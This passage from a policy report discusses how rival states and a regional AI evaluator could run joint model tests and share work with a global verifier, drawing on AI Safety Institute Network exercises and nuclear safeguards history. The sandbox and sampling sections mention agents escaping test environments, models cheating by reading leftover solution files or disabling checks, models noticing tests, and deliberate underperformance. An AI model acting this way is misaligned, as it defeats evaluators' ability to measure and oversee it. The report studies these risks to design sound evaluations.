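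The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language test, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers both tests of agents. Canada and Kenya also took part in the last two exercises, mainly by translating tasks, marking answers and analysing results. The United States is not among the participants listed after the pilot.

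These governments mostly get on well, and they were studying methods rather than deciding whether to restrict a product, so no team had much reason to cheat. The exercises provide good evidence of the mistakes honest teams make, but none about how a dishonest team would behave.

### What the institutes have agreed

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight practices that the Network's members support. Evaluators should set a clear objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and choose test conditions that suit the objective. They should check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings to non-specialists. They should also state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures.

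The members did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the tested ability could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, or what to keep secret. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and did not yet know how best to test whole AI systems.

In July 2026 the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, turned some of this into instructions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that use existing tasks and score the answers automatically. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most questions about agents, and the writing of new tests. A region with neglected languages and its own kinds of fraud would need all three. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

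A formal standard is further off. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would set common methods for benchmarks and red teaming. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended the April meeting that considered it. That makes the committee a more realistic sample of rivals than the Network. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) still lists the document as under development. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects not ready for a full standard, and it covers only systems that take in text and produce text. MLCommons, an industry group whose test prompts the Network used in its language test, is helping to write the part on what makes a good benchmark. It has useful experience, but it also has its own benchmarks to promote.

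### Choosing the question

A joint test needs a question specific enough that the teams still agree on what the test was for once they have the scores. For example, they could ask whether the model, with its safeguards off, can break into more than half of a set of practice systems that resemble the region's banking software. "Is this model safe?" is a poor question because each government can read its own answer into the result.

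France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends starting with the decision the evaluation will inform and the results that would change it. Rival states should put this in writing. They might agree, for example, that if the model breaks into more than half of the systems, their banks will get the details 90 days before any ministry buys the model. A government that dislikes the threshold can then object before it knows whether the model will exceed it.

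### Fixing the tasks and the scoring

Researchers in many fields "preregister" their experiments, meaning they commit to a plan before collecting data. In the version that NAAIMES recommends, the evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report, complete except for the results, before they start work on the model.

The tasks should be split into three sets. The first has perhaps two to five tasks, which testers use to see how the model behaves. The second is a much larger tuning set, which they use to find the instructions and settings that work best. The final set is for the reported score, and testers don't look at it until they have finished tuning. A team that tunes on the final tasks will find instructions that happen to suit those tasks, and its score will be too high. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final set, but adds that a large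 collection needs a smaller share for tuning.

A developer that obtained the final tasks could train its model on them, and a state that wants a local company's model to do well has a motive to leak them. The usual sign of a leak is that the model does much better on older tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends keeping a large share of any test set unpublished, partly to allow this comparison.

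Rival teams could each write half of the final tasks and exchange them only when both are ready to start. If the model did suspiciously well on one half, they would know to investigate that half first, although it might just be easier. Each team could also give the other a hash of its task file at the beginning, to prove later that it had not swapped any tasks.

Scoring causes at least as many arguments. In the language test, a third AI model judged the answers and people from the institutes checked its work. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Usually the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The AI judge accepted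 an answer that mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The human marker rejected it.

The agents were harder to score. Seah and colleagues found that one AI judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. People also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent did harm by unblocking a website or sending personal data to a doctor. Rival teams should agree before the test how to score such cases. During the test, one person from each state should mark the same sample of answers without seeing the other's marks or the AI judge's.

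### When a translation changes the test

Translating a task literally can make it invalid. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts about misuse no longer made sense in Canada. For example, the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired there in 2016, so a model could not help anyone infringe it.

Testing agents adds another problem because their tools also contain text that has to be translated. If the translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the mismatch makes the agent fail even if it could otherwise do the task. Some adaptations worked well. For example, the translators of the Hindi tasks replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money.

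The Farsi results show how translation can make a model look safer than it is. On tasks about leaking sensitive information, one agent passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts found that the agent was often worse at using the translated tools, so it could not finish the harmful task. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models become more capable. A regional evaluator testing in a local language could easily mistake this kind of failure for safety, so it should be suspicious of a good safety score if the logs contain many unfinished attempts.

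Evaluators can also look for bad translations statistically. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether test questions keep their difficulty in translation, using 568,900 answers from about 100 fairly small models. Item response theory comes from the design of school exams. It estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker. In its simplest form:

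chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, but only 27% of the time if translation makes the task one unit harder. Most models are weaker in Khmer than in English, so nearly every task will seem somewhat harder after translation. If a task's difficulty shifts far more or far less than the others', the translation is probably bad, and a native speaker should check it.

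### Agreeing on the settings

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

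On a reading test scored from 0 to 100, the model scored 82.7 when the American team tested it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 73.3 when Britain's did. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. The institutes do not attribute the gap to a bug.

A gap between rival teams' results would be harder to deal with if it came from unequal effort than if it came from a bug. A team that wants a model to look harmless can stop trying early without falsifying anything. The signs of this are a short tuning record, basic instructions, and logs full of refusals that nobody tried to get around.

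NAAIMES says that the scoring should always be the same, but that teams may need different instructions to find out what a model can do. Rival teams could therefore agree on the scoring, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and let each side write its own instructions. Each team would keep a record of everything it tried. The higher score would count once the other team had checked it, so a team that made little effort couldn't lower the result.

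The limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) should be high enough that raising it no longer helps the model succeed. In the hacking test, Britain, the EU and Australia raised the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens and got almost no extra successes. Newer models may make better use of a high limit, so the teams should repeat this check for each one.

The teams also need to confirm they are testing the same model. Both teams can check the hash of open weights, but a hosting company may compress the model to save memory, which can make it perform worse. A quick comparison with published scores should reveal any serious drop in performance.

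### Why one run is not enough

AI models often give different answers to the same question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. For a single question, the chance that four different tries, picked at random from the six, are all correct is:

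(ways to choose 4 from the correct tries) ÷ (ways to choose 4 from all 6)

A model that gets five of its six tries right has a single-try score of 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries, and all four are correct in five of them, so its consistency score is only 33%.

Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models are probably more reliable on ordinary questions. Even people got only 90.8% of the original questions right on average. But the difference between the two scores is still a good reason not to test a hospital chatbot once and report that it works.

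For dangerous abilities, a single run can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model breaks into a system on one attempt in ten, a single run will probably suggest that it can't. An attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of success:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

In the hacking test, agents often solved a task in some attempts but not in others. On one of the two benchmarks, this happened on 49% of tasks for one agent and 57% for the other, with ten attempts per task. The uncertainty in the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a reasonable starting point. The language test's results came from one run per language, which Vij and colleagues list as a limitation.

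### Testing in a secure environment

AI agents have already left test environments and reached outside systems, so an evaluator should assume that any agent might try. It should run agents in a "sandbox", an isolated computer or part of one where they can use software without affecting anything else. For a joint test, the sandbox should have no connection to the internet or to either state's networks, and should contain only fake passwords and data. It should log every attempted outside connection, and an observer from either state should be able to switch it off. If the terms of access require the model to stay on the developer's servers, the sandbox needs a single restricted connection to them.

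Isolation can also spoil a test. In the hacking exercise, a search of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Both agents failed one task in all ten attempts. In the log that the institutes examined, the agent could not download a file that was available on the open internet. The instructions for another task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look less capable than it is, so someone from each team should solve every task inside the sandbox before the model tries it.

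A model may also cheat. NAAIMES warns that models can score highly without solving the task, for example by looking up the answer online, finding a leftover solution file, or disabling the check that would have caught a mistake. A surprisingly short solution to a hard task is a reason to check the log for cheating.

A model that realises it is being tested is a harder problem. In the fraud exercise, the testers asked an agent to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. The agent did so, but described the task as a simulation and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English alone, one agent seemed aware of a simulation at least twice and the other at least five times. These results don't show whether the agents would have refused a real request.

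Teams can make the simulated tools behave more like real ones, then run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. They should report anything the model says about being tested. A model that says nothing about it may still have noticed, and evaluators do not yet have a good way to find out.

### Having a second team repeat the work

The second team needs to repeat only some of the tasks, but it should pick them at random after the first team has handed in its results. Otherwise the first team could take extra care over the tasks it knew someone would check. The Network has done something similar on a small scale. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own set-ups to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

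Suppose teams from State A and State B each run 400 tasks on the same model. The model succeeds on 240 tasks (60%) in Team A's run and 208 (52%) in Team B's. If the teams drew their tasks separately from a larger collection, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example. The 8-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 45 comparisons.

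The teams can learn much more if they ran the same 400 tasks, because they can compare the results task by task:

| | Team B succeeded | Team B failed |
|---|---|---|
| Team A succeeded | 200 | 40 |
| Team A failed | 8 | 152 |

The teams got the same result on 352 tasks. If only luck separated them, the other 48 should split roughly 24 to 24, but they split 40 to 8. The standard error for this paired comparison is:

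√(40 + 8 − (40 − 8)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

In the paired comparison, the same gap is almost five standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because neither team could have drawn an easier set of tasks.

Pairing also saves money. If Team B repeated only 100 of Team A's tasks and the two teams disagreed at the same rate, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. That is as precise as having each team run 400 tasks of its own.

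### Tracing the gap

The teams now know that something other than luck separates their scores, but not which of them made a mistake. They should read the logs for the 48 tasks together. Suppose they find these reasons for the 40 tasks that only Team A solved:

| What the logs show | Tasks | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Team B's length limit cut off the answer | 15 | Raise the limit |
| Team B's software did not recognise a correct answer | 10 | Fix the scoring |
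| Team A's agent found the answer in a leftover file | 5 | Delete the file |
| No obvious cause | 10 | None |

Both teams then make the corrections and run all 400 tasks again. If they reran only the 40 tasks on which Team B did worse, its score would almost certainly rise. If the corrections work as expected and nothing else changes, Team A now has 235 successes and Team B has 233. Their results still differ on 18 tasks, but Team A alone succeeded on 10 of these and Team B alone on 8, which looks like luck.

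If a large gap between the teams' scores remains, they could exchange instructions and each run 100 tasks with the other's. If both teams score higher with Team A's instructions, Team A did a better job of getting the model to perform, and its score is the better estimate of what the model can do. If Team A still scores higher than Team B when using Team B's instructions, the cause is Team A's computers or its conduct. Staff from both states should then run a sample of tasks together on one machine.

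### One report, with room for disagreement

Two governments that can't agree on a result may be tempted to publish the midpoint between their teams' scores. In the example, that would be 56%, which neither team measured. A single figure published without a range or each team's own result is a sign that diplomats negotiated it.

The report should give both scores, explain what the teams corrected, and include a confidence interval. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. The department also advises disclosing conflicts of interest, which in a joint test would include ties to any developer that a team's government owns, funds or hopes to attract.

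Either team should be able to add a short signed dissent to the report, but not to delay it. The dissent should identify the tasks or logs behind the objection. If one team thinks that 20 of the practice banking systems were unrealistically easy to break into, readers can exclude those 20 and see whether the result changes. If a dissent doesn't cite any specific tasks or logs, the objection probably came from a ministry rather than from the team. The evaluator should keep the complete logs whether or not a team dissents, so that another institute or a future global verifier can recheck the work.

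## Dividing the work with a global verifier

When two teams test the same model, a gap between their scores can expose a mistake. Two permanent inspectorates that repeat each other's routine work every year learn far less for their money. The IAEA and Euratom duplicated work in this way across Western Europe until 1992. A regional AI evaluator doesn't have that problem yet, because no worldwide body checks AI. Its founders can avoid it by deciding early which tasks it would share with a global verifier and which outside results it would accept.

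### Two inspectorates in one plant

In the early 1970s, the IAEA and Euratom negotiated an agreement on inspecting the members of the European Community that had no nuclear weapons. It requires them to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication. The IAEA must make full use of Euratom's system and take Euratom's inspections into account when deciding how many of its own to carry out.

In practice, Euratom and the IAEA duplicated much of each other's work. At some types of plant, Euratom's inspectors did the work while the IAEA's inspectors watched, which the two bodies called the "observation regime". At others, inspectors from both worked as a "joint team". *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that fuel factories took up 60% of the inspection effort, although it lists only seven of them among 129 plants. It also reports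 that the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in 1990. Euratom presumably took at least as many, so their separate laboratories would have handled over 600 samples when about half that number would have been enough. Each body was also developing its own video surveillance system.

The IAEA and Euratom reviewed their work in 1991 and found that the IAEA was putting far more effort into Euratom's members than it did elsewhere. This was roughly the reverse of what the agreement intended, since Euratom already had a strong inspectorate.

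### One job, one person

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels on 28 April 1992. It ended both the observation regime and the joint teams. Under the rule of "one job, one person", a single inspector does each task, and both bodies use quality checks to satisfy themselves that the work is sound. At a yearly stock count, for example, one inspector might measure fuel while the other checks the accounting records.

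At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors count the whole stock once a year and make three shorter visits at three-month intervals. One inspector from either Euratom or the IAEA can make a short visit alone, or the two bodies can divide the visits equally. Euratom's staff may install and remove the surveillance cameras, but the IAEA also relies on the recordings, so it needs evidence that each camera was in the location Euratom recorded. The cameras are in sealed units with devices that indicate their location, and staff from both bodies review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

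The partners also agreed to share laboratories, so that one sample could serve both, and to develop instruments and train inspectors together. At one factory making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, they planned to replace the continuous presence of inspectors with instruments and visits of four or five days a month.

The table gives the IAEA's effort in inspector-days a year:

| Where | Before | After | Reduction |
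|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 | 86% |
| One mixed-oxide fuel factory | 650 | 330 | 49% |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel factory | 410 | 290 | 29% |
| All plants under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 | 60% |

The 60% overstates what the reform achieved, because two large plants closed during the same period and the first mixed-oxide factory was not fully operating. The three factories in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved. Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say how much of the rest came from the closures, and they worked for the department whose reform they were describing. At the German factory, which is the clearest case, the IAEA limited its visits mainly to those its own rules required and sent one inspector to the shorter ones. It used the time saved across the region for other work, such as inspections in the newly independent states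 of the former Soviet Union.

An AI evaluator can skip almost all of the observation stage, because watching another team's test on a screen reveals little that isn't in the logs, and reading the logs later takes less time. The exception is a test of a risky agent, where an observer needs to be present to switch off the sandbox.

### Why the IAEA refused to delegate

Blix ruled out replacing the IAEA's own inspections with Euratom's reports, even though Euratom was capable and the IAEA could have saved even more this way. He told the IAEA's board in June 1992 that its members would not accept arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA needed enough information to draw its own conclusions.

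Blix had to consider countries outside Europe. If Egypt had wanted to know whether Germany was diverting plutonium, and the IAEA had simply repeated Euratom's findings, Egypt would have been relying on the Europeans' assessment of themselves. Other regions could also have demanded the same treatment for much weaker inspectorates. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought parts of the approach could work elsewhere, but only where a partner's technical abilities let the IAEA keep its conclusions independent.

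A verifier works in partnership, rather than delegating, if it keeps control of the evidence. Its partner can drive to the plant, carry the camera and take the sample, but the verifier must decide what to check, be able to detect tampering, and see the raw data rather than a summary. A global AI verifier could work with a regional evaluator on the same terms by choosing some of the tasks itself and reading the complete logs.

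By the beginning of 2010, the IAEA had finished introducing "integrated safeguards" in the EU, under which it can cut routine visits to a state once it is satisfied that the state has no undeclared nuclear material. *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the IAEA and Euratom then revised their joint procedures for the main types of plant. In June 2011 they set up a group to look for more ways for the IAEA to use Euratom's work.

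That group met while the IAEA was moving to a "state-level concept", which meant assessing each state as a whole, on all the information available, rather than plant by plant. Koutsoyannopoulos and colleagues report that the European Commission suggested adding regional factors to these assessments. The Commission had an obvious interest in this, since Euratom's work would count for more. But the request was reasonable, because a state that pays for a second inspectorate will want to know how it affects the first one's workload.

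### The four-party agreement

The four-party agreement of December 1991 brought all of Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear material under IAEA inspection before either had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each government could tell its nationalists that it had accepted inspection as an equal partner of its neighbour.

The agreement's basic bargain resembles Euratom's, but ABACC is a much smaller partner, and the IAEA's inspectors needed three years to take it seriously. A new AI evaluator should expect a similar wait, which it could shorten by publishing its methods and inviting an experienced institute to rerun some of its first tests.

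Both countries also worried about the state-level concept. Brazil asked how the IAEA would measure something as subjective as a state's "level of cooperation", and how it would use information from other governments. Argentina found the plan unclear. After consultations, the IAEA assured its members that the concept would not create new obligations or replace the additional protocol. These assurances settled Brazil's main concerns.

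### Can it replace the additional protocol?

The argument over the additional protocol is partly about the words "pending this" in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 exception. The exception lets the group's members sell enrichment technology to countries with a regional inspection system, and "pending this" means it applies until those countries have a protocol. Several nuclear experts read these words as an expectation that Argentina and Brazil would eventually sign one, whereas Brazil treated the regional system as an alternative.

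There is a decent case for the Brazilian reading. Few states with an additional protocol also let a neighbour's experts check their declared material, and some protocols don't provide the wider access that additional protocols are known for. India's, which the IAEA approved in 2009, omits that access as well as reports on nuclear imports, uranium production and research on making fuel.

However, a second check of declared material can't make up for a missing search for undeclared material when neither inspectorate may look in unlisted buildings. The four-party agreement therefore works well as a check on what Argentina and Brazil declare, but it is a poor substitute for the wider access the protocol gives inspectors.

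Argentina has more reason to sign than Brazil because it exports more nuclear technology and would benefit from foreign confidence. But signing without Brazil could damage ABACC. An AI agreement could face the same strain if one member let a global verifier into its data centres and the others refused. Its founders should say in advance that any member may accept more inspection than the agreement requires, as long as it tells the others first.

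### Who might become the global AI verifier

The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in Geneva in July 2026, but neither carries out inspections. The panel warned that governments might not get the evidence they need until it was too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A regional evaluator could supply some of that evidence, especially on languages and types of fraud that the large institutes haven't studied.

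The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is closer to practical testing. In March 2025 it adopted a standard for benchmarking "foundation models", the large general-purpose models that other products build on. A state-backed Chinese academy is leading the effort to turn the standard into a shared testing system. Stokel-Walker argues that China has understood better than its rivals that standards bodies make the rules when treaties are out of reach. A region with ties to both China and the Network's members may therefore face two sets of testing methods. Such a region should keep logs detailed enough to report its results in either format, which costs much less than testing everything twice.

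The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of 22 leaders, including those of Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Germany. They want companies to test models before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask regional organisations to coordinate standards and help every region get access to trusted evaluation, which is close to what a regional evaluator would do. They are more cautious about a global body, and ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

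Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took up the idea at the UN on 26 September. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Balakrishnan wanted states to consider a framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves much of the detail for later. He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the ITU and the IAEA. The ITU mainly helps states agree on technical standards, while the IAEA also sends inspectors to check compliance. Singapore could reasonably start with an ITU-style body, but it would still need a verifier.

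Britain is pursuing its own agreement, the Manchester Compact, through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026), the compact would rest on four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Britain promised to publish details of new standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 and offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

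The offer of expertise may be more useful to a new evaluator than the compact itself. The British institute knows how to test advanced models and could recheck a regional team's first results. Not every government will see the institute as neutral, since Britain is also developing an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). Britain also has no law yet that would make the principle of independent checks binding at home, and it is seeking international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

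Academic plans for an AI agency, such as Belfield's, are more specific about inspection than diplomats have been. A future verifier could use these plans from its first day, but they don't oblige the governments that host the chips to let it in.

### The American objection

The United States opposes global governance of AI. On 1 September 2026, a White House official said the US would ask G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, drawing on a Reuters report). Three weeks later, President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

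Earlier the same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to address the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes their position as close to the opposite of his. American companies may therefore cooperate with evaluators even while their government opposes a global evaluator, though they can stop whenever cooperation becomes inconvenient.

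China did not sign the leaders' call either, which seriously weakens any plan for a global verifier. By the figures Gomes cites, an agency that could not inspect either country would reach only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputing performance. It could still test both countries' open-weight models, but so can a regional evaluator.

Delay also has causes unrelated to Trump. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The UN has 193 members, and even its supporters admit that agreement among them is nearly impossible. The IAEA offers some hope because it was founded during the Cold War, but both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it. A region could wait a long time for a similar agreement on AI.

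### Who should do what

The regional evaluator should be useful without a global verifier and easy to connect to one. The table proposes how to divide the main tasks between the two.

| Task | For now | If a global verifier exists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on methods | The Network and the standards bodies | The verifier, after consulting the regions |
| Testing dangerous abilities | National institutes with good access; the region reruns a sample | The verifier, with regional staff on its teams |
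| Testing in local languages | The regional evaluator | The regional evaluator; the verifier rechecks a sample |
| Counting chips at declared data centres | Regional inspectors, where members agree | Regional inspectors make routine visits; the verifier joins some at short notice |
| Looking for undeclared data centres | Each government, with whatever it has | The verifier, helped by tips from neighbours |
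| Deciding whether a state broke a global rule | Nobody, since no such rule exists | The verifier |

The regional evaluator keeps local-language work in both columns because a global body would have to hire hundreds of specialists to replace it. The global verifier takes over the search for hidden data centres because neighbouring countries may be too friendly to search thoroughly, or so hostile that nobody believes their findings. The verifier should also make the final judgement on compliance with a global rule, since a region could otherwise protect a member by declaring the matter closed.

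The two bodies should write down how much work they expect to save and review the figure after three years. The European agreement required the IAEA and Euratom to avoid duplication, but they still ended up with over 600 samples when 300 would have been enough. A written estimate of the savings would have given people grounds to object sooner.

### Accepting another body's results

Most results that a regional evaluator uses will come from somewhere else. It needs rules for deciding which to believe, and a global verifier will need the same rules for the region's own results. A founding agreement could put them this way:

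> The Evaluator may adopt another body's result only if that body identifies the exact model it tested, supplies the tasks, settings and complete logs, and lets the Evaluator choose which records to recheck. The Evaluator shall publish what it rechecked. It shall not adopt a result that the other body took from somebody else without doing its own testing.

The last sentence prevents one test from being mistaken for several. Without it, a British team could test a model, a regional evaluator could adopt the British result, and a global verifier could then adopt the region's. A health ministry would see three institutions in agreement, although only the British team had run a test.

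Some bodies can't meet these conditions because their tests are classified or a developer has limited what they may share. Where confidentiality is the only obstacle, the Evaluator's staff could read the logs on the other body's premises. Otherwise, the Evaluator can pass the result on to its members with a note that another body reported it and the Evaluator has not checked it.

The Evaluator should act faster on warnings than on reassurances. If a foreign institute supplies a log in which a model breaks into a copy of a bank's software, the Evaluator can repeat the attack in an afternoon and warn the region's banks the same day. If the institute reports that it tried for a month and found nothing, the Evaluator has to ask how hard it tried, with which tools, and in which languages. Every adopted result should lapse when the developer changes the model in a way that could affect the result.

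The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) could make this easier. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also want the Network to help make results comparable and accessible across regions. A common format would save a small evaluator a lot of conversion work. But the logs needed to check whether a dangerous result is real will often be sensitive, so the evaluator would still have to negotiate access to them.

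### How many records to recheck

A verifier can't repeat everything, and it doesn't need to. Suppose a regional evaluator gives it 20,000 records, each containing the log and score of one attempt at a task. That is a year's work for the evaluator in the earlier sample budget. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier rechecks n of them at random, then:

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

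If 5% are false, 59 records are enough for a 95% chance:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.952

That is only 0.3% of the pile. The verifier would need about the same number if the pile held two million records, because the formula depends on the share that is false. It needs slightly fewer for a small pile, such as 51 for a batch of 200 records with ten false ones. When falsification is rarer, the verifier has to recheck more records, and if only 1% are false it needs 299.

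The regional evaluator must give the verifier a hash of every record before the verifier chooses its sample. Otherwise, the evaluator could correct any false records in the sample before handing them over. The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the effective share of false records falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the verifier needs to sample 119 records. A single rerun is weak evidence, so the verifier should first read the log and score it again, then repeat the attempt several times if the result still looks odd. A single false record might be a clerical mistake, so the verifier should respond by checking a larger sample rather than accusing the evaluator.

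The right number of checks also depends on how many results a cheat would have to falsify. Suppose a test has 400 tasks, and a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds on more than half. If the model succeeded on 240, a cheat would have to falsify at least 40 results to make it pass as safe, and 28 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one of them. If it succeeded on 204, four false results would be enough, and the verifier would have to recheck 211 tasks for the same chance. The verifier should therefore check much more thoroughly when the overall score is close to the threshold, or rerun the whole test.

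Random checks can't detect records that were never submitted. If a team ran a test three times and submitted only the most convenient run, every record in the sample would be genuine. Requiring teams to register each run before it starts makes this harder, and the verifier may be able to find missing runs in the developer's own logs of requests to the model. Sampling also can't detect low-effort instructions, tasks that were too easy, or a model that deliberately performed badly, because the records would still be accurate. A state could also keep its most capable model out of the evaluation. To find that model, the verifier would need a whistleblower, evidence of unexplained electricity use, or good information from a neighbouring state.
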